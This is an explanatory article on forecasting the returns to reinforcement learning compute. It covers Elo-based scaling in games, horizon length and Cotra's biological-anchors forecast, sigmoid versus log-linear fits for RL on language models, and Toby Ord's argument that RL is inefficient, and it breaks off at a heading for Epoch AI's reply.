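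Forecasters cannot use intrinsic performance to predict scores beyond those already observed. They cannot convert an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁸ into a score until someone has trained agents with 10¹⁸ FLOP and measured their scores. They need a measure that changes smoothly and can be extrapolated past the data. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes met both requirements. In the easy version, ten times the compute cut that ratio by 60%.

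### A test a hundred times beyond the data

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied Elo ratings to single-player games. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a survival game in which the agent explores, fights and descends through levels, and set aside 1,024 versions of each game for testing. They compared every pair of agents on each version, counting the higher score as a win and a tie as half a win. They then computed Elo from the results and set a randomly acting agent's rating to zero.

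They first tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four model sizes at each of several compute budgets, then fitted power laws to the combinations that did best when they resampled the seeds. Using runs of up to 10¹⁶ FLOP, they predicted settings for 10¹⁷ FLOP. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in StarPilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings they found.

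Next they varied model size at fixed compute, as in the equal-compute method for language models, with ten seeds for each size. The best size, measured in FLOP per game frame, grew as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much.

They then fitted a line to the best Elo at each budget from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP:

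StarPilot: Elo = 241 · log₁₀C − 3,186

Craftax: Elo = 224 · log₁₀C − 1,987

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error in Elo | Error in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 | +5.8 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 | −6.4 |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 | +11.3 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 | +11.4 |

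The last column shows how much the forecast error would shift the win rate from 50%. An agent as good as the 10¹⁹ forecast would beat the real agent about 61% of the time.

Average reward gave much worse forecasts. In StarPilot, a similar line fitted the rewards well up to 10¹⁷ FLOP but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, the line did not fit even the runs used to draw it. Elo ignores the size of a win, so a new skill that earns a large bonus distorts it less. However, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the rating has no meaning outside the group of agents they compared, so a forecast of 2,267 Elo does not show what the agent will be able to do.

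They describe the predictions as reliable up to a hundred times the fitted compute. That seems generous for the last factor of ten. According to the fitted lines, the agents should have reached their 10¹⁹ ratings with less than half the compute. The 10¹⁹ runs used only the predicted model size, so the fairest comparison is with the predicted size at 10¹⁸. On that basis, the StarPilot agents gained 210 of the 241 points forecast for the last factor of ten, while the Craftax agents gained only 123 of 224. The Craftax curve may be flattening, or the settings may have been wrong at that scale. We can't tell which from one run size per game.

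The largest Craftax agents scored 54.0% on the benchmark, where the previous published best was 20.6%. They used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion. The researchers optimized for compute efficiency, so the result is not evidence of better sample efficiency.

### Where the smaller model did better

In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. If more compute always favoured larger models, the lead would have switched only once.

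Zheng and colleagues suggest that the rules of the game caused this. On most levels, the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level, the door is already open but lies inside a mountain, so fighting is easier to learn than finding the way down. The agents learned to fight first. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they learned to enter the dungeon and largely stopped fighting, although fighting still earned rewards.

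An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a larger network to hold both. The smaller model also sees more frames for the same compute, which gave it the advantage during the switch. The success rates for the two skills are consistent with this explanation, though the researchers present it as a conjecture. The switch resembles ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

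Because the effect depends on how a game's rewards interact with the learning algorithm, they doubt that every environment has a scaling law. The overall trend in Craftax held despite this one reversal. But someone whose runs stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would have drawn the wrong conclusion about model size, and a smooth curve up to 10¹⁷ FLOP does not rule out another reversal beyond that. They also tested only one learning algorithm.

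### Horizon length

Games and real tasks differ in horizon length, the time before an action's result is known. A player who shoots at an enemy finds out almost at once whether the shot hit, while a manager who hires someone may wait a year to find out whether the hire worked out. The longer the delay, the more actions could have caused the result, and the more examples the learner needs to work out which ones mattered.

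Hilton and colleagues isolated this effect with handwritten digits. The agent labelled one digit at a time and received its reward immediately, but they made the training algorithm spread credit for each reward over earlier actions as well. A setting h, from 1 to 256, controlled how far back the credit went. Their theory predicts that the variance of each update, a measure of its noise, is roughly

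Σ + Π · (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise in the task itself, and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong actions. Π is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. A learner can cancel the extra noise by averaging over proportionally more examples. The data needed to reach a given accuracy should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. The measurements closely followed this pattern, except at short horizons and in larger models.

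Suppose a task needs 1 million interactions plus 100,000 for each unit of horizon. Going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the total from 1.1 million to 2 million, less than double. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it from 11 million to 101 million, about nine times as many. The calculation assumes that each step is independent of the last, which is false for most games, and it ignores the difficulty of finding a rewarding action.

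### The biological-anchors forecast

Horizon length was central to Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its main estimates used the human brain as a guide to the size of the model. The training compute was

F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, H is the seconds of experience per useful data point, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain. She divided this by about 30, a typical ratio of computation to parameters, to get a P of about 3 × 10¹⁴.

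If we assume for simplicity that the model needs one data point per parameter, the training compute is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × H, or 3 × 10³⁰ × H. Cotra used a fitted relation instead of this assumption.

| Horizon | H in seconds | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| One hour | 3,600 | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| One day | 86,400 | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| One year | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10³⁷ |

Even the smallest figure is about ten million times the compute used for GPT-3. Cotra's own medians ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained on short horizons could already automate a meaningful share of work, such as customer service, but that transformative work might require abilities that evolution had shaped over whole lifetimes, which would mean a horizon of years.

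Hilton and colleagues' result supports part of this calculation. Cotra assumed that the data needed is proportional to the horizon. The result confirms this only when the horizon is long enough for the fixed amount of data to be negligible. In the invented example above, increasing the horizon from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the data by only 92. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether realistic tasks have long enough horizons for the fixed amount to be negligible. They also did not test rare and noisy rewards, which Cotra's "effective" horizon covered.

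The report also included cruder anchors, such as the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. Combining the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms put the most likely date around the 2050s.

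Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected that the amount of computation the brain uses is weak evidence of how much a quite different machine would need. He also expected someone to find a new approach well before the 2050s that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, replies that no such change has occurred and that progress has continued to come largely from compute, but accepts that he was right to expect an earlier date. Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022.

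According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest error was in algorithmic progress, the yearly gain in what developers can achieve with the same compute. Cotra had estimated it at about 30% a year, relying mainly on a study of image classifiers, and said she had researched this input least. Epoch later put it at 200%. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist had pointed out this weakness at the time, arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers.

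With the other inputs included, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year under Cotra's assumptions and 10.7 a year according to Epoch's data. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten is right that the choice of horizon hardly affected the central date, because the high and low anchors cancelled out in the average, but it understates how far choosing a single horizon could move that date. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than 13 years of growth at Cotra's rate and about seven at Epoch's. The right horizon is still a guess. The AI Futures team, whose estimate the retrospective cites, thought AI would need a horizon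 of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously accelerating its own development.

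## Fitting learning curves for reinforcement learning on language models

Game-playing agents start from random play, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining and can already solve some of the problems. The model's results are pass rates, which cannot exceed 100% and usually level off well below that. A learning curve for language models therefore needs a starting level and a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) proposed an S-shaped curve with both and tested it in experiments using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one training chip running for one hour).

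### The sigmoid curve

The formula is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate before it. A is the asymptote, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steep the curve is. The gain already made divided by the gain still to come equals (C/C_mid)^B. If B is 1.5, ten times the compute multiplies that ratio by about 32. Far beyond the midpoint, the remaining gap shrinks as C^(−B). The last part of the curve is therefore a power law with a limit, like the one for pretraining loss, except that the pass rate rises toward its limit while the loss falls.

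Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems that a program could check. They fitted the curve in four steps:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems at random and train on the rest. Each update uses 16 attempts at each of 48 problems.
2. Every 100 updates, have the model attempt each of the 1,000 problems 16 times and record the pass rate.
3. Drop the measurements from about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is roughly one pass through the training problems. The pass rate climbs quickly there and does not follow the later curve.
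4. Try ceilings from 45% to 80% in steps of half a point, each with 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. Fit B for every combination and keep the one with the smallest squared errors.

They ran their best recipe three times to see how much chance affected the result. The fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points, so they treat differences of less than two points as noise.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fits a sigmoid to its learning curves because a plain power law gave unstable estimates of the performance ceiling. On the paper's longest run, a power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 100%, and one fitted from 5,000 to 50,000 gave 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% for both ranges, and the run did level off near 65%.

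### The test at 100,000 GPU-hours

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run and continued training to 100,000. The later pass rates closely followed the prediction. This is an extrapolation by a factor of two, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000.

This part of the curve was also easy to predict. The fit for this run had a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. With these values, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The pass rate could rise by only about three points, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. A second test extended the curve for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. That model had made about 90% of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, where the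 fitted data ended.

The test is better evidence that a good recipe keeps working over a long run. Many recipes stop working during long runs. When Khatri and colleagues used a recipe based on DeepSeek's, training became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, with the length limit cutting off a growing share of the model's answers. In their experiments, training usually broke down once this share reached 10–15%, so they recommend monitoring it.

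### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed a basic recipe one choice at a time, using about 4,000 GPU-hours for each comparison. Two of these changes raised the ceiling substantially.

One was the update rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. (Researchers call it a loss, but it is unrelated to the error in predicting the next token.) Under DAPO, a common rule, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has moved past a set limit. CISPO, a newer rule, caps the weight of such a token but lets the model keep learning from it. CISPO and GSPO, which applies the limit to whole answers, both had much higher ceilings than DAPO.

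Numerical precision also affected the ceiling. One program writes the rollouts and another updates the model, and rounding makes them give slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so the rounding errors affect training. Calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Other choices, such as how the recipe averaged over answers of different lengths and how it scaled rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Generating new rollouts while the model was still updating also sped up training, partly because fewer GPUs sat idle. Less idle time counts as faster learning only because the curve measures compute in GPU-hours.

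These results depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within two points of each other. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. The extra precision also made little difference, though it still helped the larger Scout model. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a fix that adds nine points in one recipe will add as many in another.

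Giving the model more room or more data per update did raise the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| With answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| With 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| With the larger Scout model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

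Longer answers and larger batches both moved the midpoint more than four times further out. A developer who compared these runs after 3,000 GPU-hours would have preferred the ones with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fit curves to avoid this mistake, but the fit helps only if the early results contain enough information about the ceiling.

### Two ceilings from the same early results

Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 25%, and the true constants of its curve are a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.5. After 8,000 GPU-hours, (10,000/8,000)^1.5 is 1.40. The gain is the 40-point gap between the starting rate and the ceiling, divided by 1 + 1.40. That is 16.7 points, so the pass rate is 41.7%.

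Suppose a forecaster has results only up to 8,000 GPU-hours and tries a ceiling of 95% instead. The best fit then has a midpoint of about 19,200 GPU-hours and a B of 1.31.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a 65% ceiling | Pass rate with a 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| 2,000 | 28.3% | 28.4% |
| 3,000 | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| 4,000 | 33.1% | 32.9% |
| 6,000 | 37.7% | 37.5% |
| 8,000 | 41.7% | 41.9% |
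| **Twice as far: 16,000** | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| **Six times as far: 50,000** | 61.7% | 79.5% |
| **Twelve times as far: 100,000** | 63.8% | 87.8% |

The curves differ by at most 0.2 points up to 8,000 GPU-hours, but by 24 points at 100,000. No statistical test could distinguish them using only data from the first 8,000 GPU-hours, because with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance alone can move a measured pass rate by about 0.4 points.

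The ceiling affects the curve's shape only once the pass rate starts to level off. Well before the midpoint, the gain is roughly (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives almost the same numbers. In the example, the run had made only 42% of its true gain when the forecaster fitted the curve, whereas Khatri and colleagues' runs had made about 90% or more.

The search in step 4 would have hidden the problem because it never tries a ceiling above 80%. A safer procedure is to fix the ceiling at several values, refit the other two constants each time, and report every ceiling that matches the results to within their noise. If the range of these ceilings is wide, the forecaster can still predict the result of the next doubling of compute to within a few points, but should not give a single figure for the ceiling.

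### Straight lines in the logarithm of compute

Other researchers avoid estimating a ceiling at all. Around its midpoint, a sigmoid is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which gives the log-linear law:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at some reference compute C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the pass rate. In the invented run, a line through the results at 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours adds 8.6 points per doubling. It predicts 50% at 16,000 GPU-hours, which is close to the true value, but 73% at 100,000. It passes 100% before 900,000. The line has one fewer constant to estimate, but it must eventually fail because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

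In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the log-linear law because most of their runs were too short to level off, so they could not have estimated a ceiling reliably. They wanted to know how pretraining affects what reinforcement learning adds later, and used chess because small models can learn it with little compute. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, then trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

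The models' pretraining loss predicted their pass rates after reinforcement learning. At 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in size (lower loss went with a higher pass rate). At 10²⁰ FLOP it was 0.99, so the order of the models by loss was almost exactly their order by pass rate. The slope b was also steeper for models that had seen more pretraining tokens. Together these give a joint law:

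R = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, and f and g are fitted functions. Since the Chinchilla formula predicts L from N and D, a forecaster can in principle estimate a model's pass rate before anyone pretrains it.

Shen and colleagues used the joint law to find the best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because a weak model gains little from reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% when the best model size is 50 million parameters to 28% when it is 680 million. These shares come from chess models thousands of times smaller than frontier systems, so they are weak evidence for how a large developer should divide its budget. The law also failed on easy puzzles,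 where the stronger models solved nearly everything and their slopes flattened. The pattern of pretraining loss and slopes also appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths, across 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

### Power laws in the error rate

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They found that performance on maths followed a power law in the resources used in training. Larger models learned more from the same compute and data, but this advantage levelled off as size increased.

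The 2025 version of the paper, which covers models up to 14 billion parameters, treats the error rate as proportional to C^(−k), where C is compute and the error rate is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. For the base models, which have had only pretraining, k was 0.0075 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.068 at 14 billion. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 2% of the smaller model's errors and 14% of the larger one's. Halving the larger model's errors would take about 27,000 times the compute, if the law held that far. With exponents this small, the power law is almost indistinguishable from the log-linear law over the range of the data.

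Tan and colleagues found that the largest model did best at every compute budget they tested, so they found no optimal model size of the kind that Chinchilla's formula gives. They attribute this to larger models having already received far more compute in pretraining. Someone choosing between existing models can use this result, but it leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model.

They also tested how many times a model can usefully train on the same problems. With the number of updates fixed, repeating each problem up to 25 times hardly changed the final error rate, while repeating it 100 times led to overfitting. This suggests that developers with few training problems can reuse them, but a curve fitted to the first few passes may miss a later decline in performance.

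### Predictions for other kinds of task

The 1,000 problems in Khatri's test came from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the curves also work for tasks outside the training set. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once on maths problems alone and once on maths and coding. They fitted the sigmoid and the log-linear law to the first 200 updates, then trained to 350 updates, which took nearly twice the compute.

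Within the fitted range, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond that range, predictions were reliable for maths and for the average across all benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning. Neither law was consistently better. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code began to level off, so the line overestimated its performance.

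Their fitted constants include a real case of the problem in the invented run. They fitted each benchmark twice, once with compute in GPU-hours and once in updates:

| Model and benchmark | Ceiling, compute in GPU-hours | Ceiling, compute in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and code, AIME 2024 (maths) | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Maths and code, LiveCodeBench (coding) | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Maths only, AIME 2024 | 36.1% | 37.9% |
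| Maths only, LiveCodeBench | 100% | 100% |

For the model trained on maths and code, changing only the unit of compute moved the fitted coding ceiling by ten points. For the model trained only on maths, which had scored 35% after 200 updates, the fitted ceiling hit the 100% limit and the fitted midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours. A fitted ceiling of 100% means only that the curve had not yet started to level off.

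Cheng, Huang and colleagues also explain why both laws fit. In their theory, reinforcement learning mainly shifts the model towards strategies that succeed, and the share of attempts that use a valid strategy grows in an S-shape. Both formulas approximate this growth over a limited range of compute, and the approximation gets worse as the range widens. The theory therefore supports short extrapolations of either law, and gives no reason to trust the fitted ceiling. (Whether such a shift can produce new abilities is a separate dispute.)

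### Problems, attempts and updates

All these curves treat compute as a single number, but a developer has to decide how to spend it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure the budget in rollouts:

C = B_p · n · M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of attempts at each problem, and M is the number of updates. With about a million rollouts and 32 problems per batch, a developer could make 8 attempts at each problem and 4,096 updates, or 512 attempts and 64 updates.

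They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main experiments used two sets of maths problems. The starting model succeeded in 30–60% of its attempts on the easy set and at most 6% on the hard set. For each value of n, they fitted a sigmoid to the pass rate, then noted which curve was highest at each budget.

With small budgets, a small n did best because it allowed many updates. But the curves for small n flattened early, and larger values overtook them as the budget grew. On the easy set, the best n rose to 512 and then stopped rising, although the researchers tested values up to 2,048. On the hard set, it stopped at a lower value. The researchers had expected a limit, since extra attempts at the same problems cannot improve a fixed model indefinitely.

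On easy problems, training with more attempts per problem mainly made the model more reliable, raising the share of problems it solved four times out of four. On hard problems, it mainly helped the model find rare successes, raising the share it solved at least once in four tries. More attempts also reduced interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. With few attempts per problem, training left some easy problems with a pass rate near zero, although the starting model had solved them at least 30% of the time.

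The number of problems per batch, B_p, mattered much less than n. On the easy set, varying n changed the pass rate by up to 9.2%, while varying B_p changed it by up to 1.9%. They recommend choosing n based on the budget, using the smallest B_p that keeps training stable, and putting the rest of the budget into updates.

Khatri and colleagues found that 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per problem gave nearly the same curve. They tested a much narrower range and kept the total number of attempts per update fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems per update. Tan and colleagues tried 4 to 32 attempts per problem and, like Cheng, Xie and colleagues, found that the best number grows with the budget.

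Each value of n, the number of attempts per problem, has its own ceiling, so a curve fitted to a run with 8 attempts predicts only what more updates with 8 attempts would achieve. A developer with ten times the budget would use more attempts and could end up above that curve.

### How far a fixed model and problem set can take a forecast

Forecasts are safest when the model, recipe and problems stay the same and the run is extended by a factor of about two. The published tests support such forecasts for maths, especially once the pass rate has begun to level off. Curves can also help a developer choose between two recipes, provided the recipes' ceilings differ by more than the two-point noise and both runs have passed their midpoints.

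None of the studies tested an extrapolation by a factor of ten or more within a single run. A forecaster who needs to extrapolate that far should give the range between a sigmoid fit and a log-linear fit, which will probably be wide. If the training recipe is unstable, performance could still fall below both fits.

A fitted ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems. ScaleRL's ceiling of 61% means that this 8-billion-parameter model, trained on that collection, would get about 61% of attempts right on 1,000 similar problems. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling, so 61% isn't a limit on reinforcement learning in general. A larger set of problems can also help. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, increasing n from 256 to 512 led to overfitting instead of further gains.

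A higher pass rate on the held-out problems does not guarantee similar progress on other tests either. In some of Khatri's small-batch runs, the held-out pass rate kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. In Tan's 2025 experiments, training on maths improved results on other maths tests but barely changed coding scores, and the 14-billion-parameter model got worse at logic puzzles.

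Successive models from a leading developer usually differ in pretraining, training recipe, answer length and the problems they are trained on, so a curve fitted to one model cannot predict the next. Shen's joint law accounts for a change in pretraining, but only when the other conditions are held fixed and only for models of up to a billion parameters. For frontier models, forecasters have to rely on the few figures developers publish about how much reinforcement learning they used and what it achieved.

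## Estimating what more reinforcement learning costs and what it adds

Because so few figures are published, forecasters often have to estimate the cost and the benefit of more reinforcement learning separately. Toby Ord has argued that the benefit will soon be too small to justify the cost. One of his arguments is that a model gets little information from each attempt. The other combines OpenAI's published charts with older estimates of the returns to pretraining.

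### The information in one attempt

A token of reinforcement learning takes only a third more operations than a token of pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 8N operations for each reinforcement learning token, where N is the number of parameters. Generating the token takes 2N, and learning from it takes 6N, the same as in pretraining.

The two differ much more in what the model finds out. Ord set out this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns at every position which token actually came next. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord puts the information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail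 check, the model learns one thing at the end of each rollout. If its pass rate on the problem is p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p · log₂p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, this is exactly 1 bit. At 1%, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and the result is rarely a surprise. A pass rate of 99% gives the same 0.08 bits, so training a model from fairly reliable to very reliable is slow.

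| Training on 10,000 tokens | Information in total | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at 3 bits per token | 30,000 bits | 3 bits |
| One rollout, pass rate 50% | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |
| One rollout, pass rate 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.000008 bits |

Pretraining therefore gives 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning in the middle row, and about 370,000 times as much in the last. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long task with many steps takes a million tokens, which would raise the ratio to about 3 million.

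Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token probably overstates how much a model learns from pretraining. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 nats is 2.85 bits, close to that estimate. But only 0.157 nats of it, or 0.23 bits per token, is above the irreducible loss and left for the model to learn. Counting only that part, the gap for a 10,000-token rollout at a 50% pass rate falls from 30,000 to about 2,300, which is still large.

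### From bits to ability

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is more useful than other information. Whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, which hardly matters for anything. A developer can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

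Some bits of information improve a model far more than others. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score five times as high, though the rewards for its 5.3 million attempts contained at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes. Pretraining provides that much information in 1.8 million tokens, at 3 bits each. DeepSeek had already pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and nobody would expect another 1.8 million to make a measurable difference.

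A few bits can have a large effect because they select among things the model can already do. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so 20 answers are enough to pick one out of a million. Pretraining supplies the candidates, which takes far more information.

The evidence fits Ord's argument better when both kinds of signal teach the same skill. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of their Qwen3 model to imitate 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger model. This copy scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, while the copy trained on maths by reinforcement learning scored 33.1% after 1.6 million attempts. The argument predicts this result because imitation gives a signal at every token. However, the solutions came from a stronger model, and frontier developers have no stronger model to copy.

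If every token of reinforcement learning gave a ten-thousandth as much information as a token of pretraining, the learning curve, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would shift to the right by four factors of ten but keep the same slope. The slope falls only if the information per token shrinks during training, which happens if the model's attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, the total number of tokens grows as the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, the slope against compute is then half what it would be with attempts of fixed length. This could explain part of the poor returns that Ord finds in OpenAI's charts.

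### A million times more compute for one GPT-sized step

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates how much reinforcement learning would bring the same gain as the step from one GPT model to the next. He uses inference, the computation a model spends on answering a question, as a common measure. The estimate has three steps:

1. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's AIME score. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. The second line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.
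2. Two older studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference has about the same effect as 100 times more training. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last.
3. A factor of 1,000 is three factors of ten. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many, so a GPT-sized step would take a million times more of it.

The evidence for step 1 is mostly slopes read off OpenAI's charts for one kind of maths test. Taken literally, a slope of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies that the full 60 points would require about a 4,300-fold increase. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is closer to Ord's round number.

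Ord also compares pairs of models. His rule implies that ten times more reinforcement learning raises scores about as much as three times more inference. Consistent with this, OpenAI's o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord finds a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, but this comparison cannot confirm the rule because he infers the amount of reinforcement learning in GPT-5 from the gap itself.

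The two estimates behind step 2 come from a 2023 Epoch AI report and Jones's study of Hex. In Jones's study, ten times more training was worth 15 times more search. At that rate, a hundred times more training is worth 225 times more search, well short of 1,000. His agents learned entirely by reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about pretraining. It does show that in Hex, scaling up reinforcement learning helped more than scaling up search by the same factor, which is the opposite of what Ord finds for language models.

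Nobody has tested the combined estimate, and multiplying exponents makes it very sensitive to its inputs. The table shows how much more reinforcement learning a GPT-sized step would take under different assumptions.

| Inference worth as much as 100 times more pretraining | Reinforcement learning half as steep as inference | Equally steep |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |
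| 225 times more, as in Hex | about 50,000 times | 225 times |

The cost argument is simpler and more secure. Early on, reinforcement learning used so little compute that developers could use ten times as much for almost no extra money. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole training budget by 5.5.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase | After a hundredfold increase |
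|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | about 50 times |

A developer in the last row could not increase reinforcement learning a millionfold. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would require replacing every GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 first version of his essay, Ord expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning before cheap growth ended. His revision a month later allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. After that, he expects most further gains from this kind of training to depend on models using more tokens per answer, which developers pay for each time someone uses the model. In his comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, reinforcement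 learning helped a little at a fixed answer length and much more by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

### Epoch AI's reply

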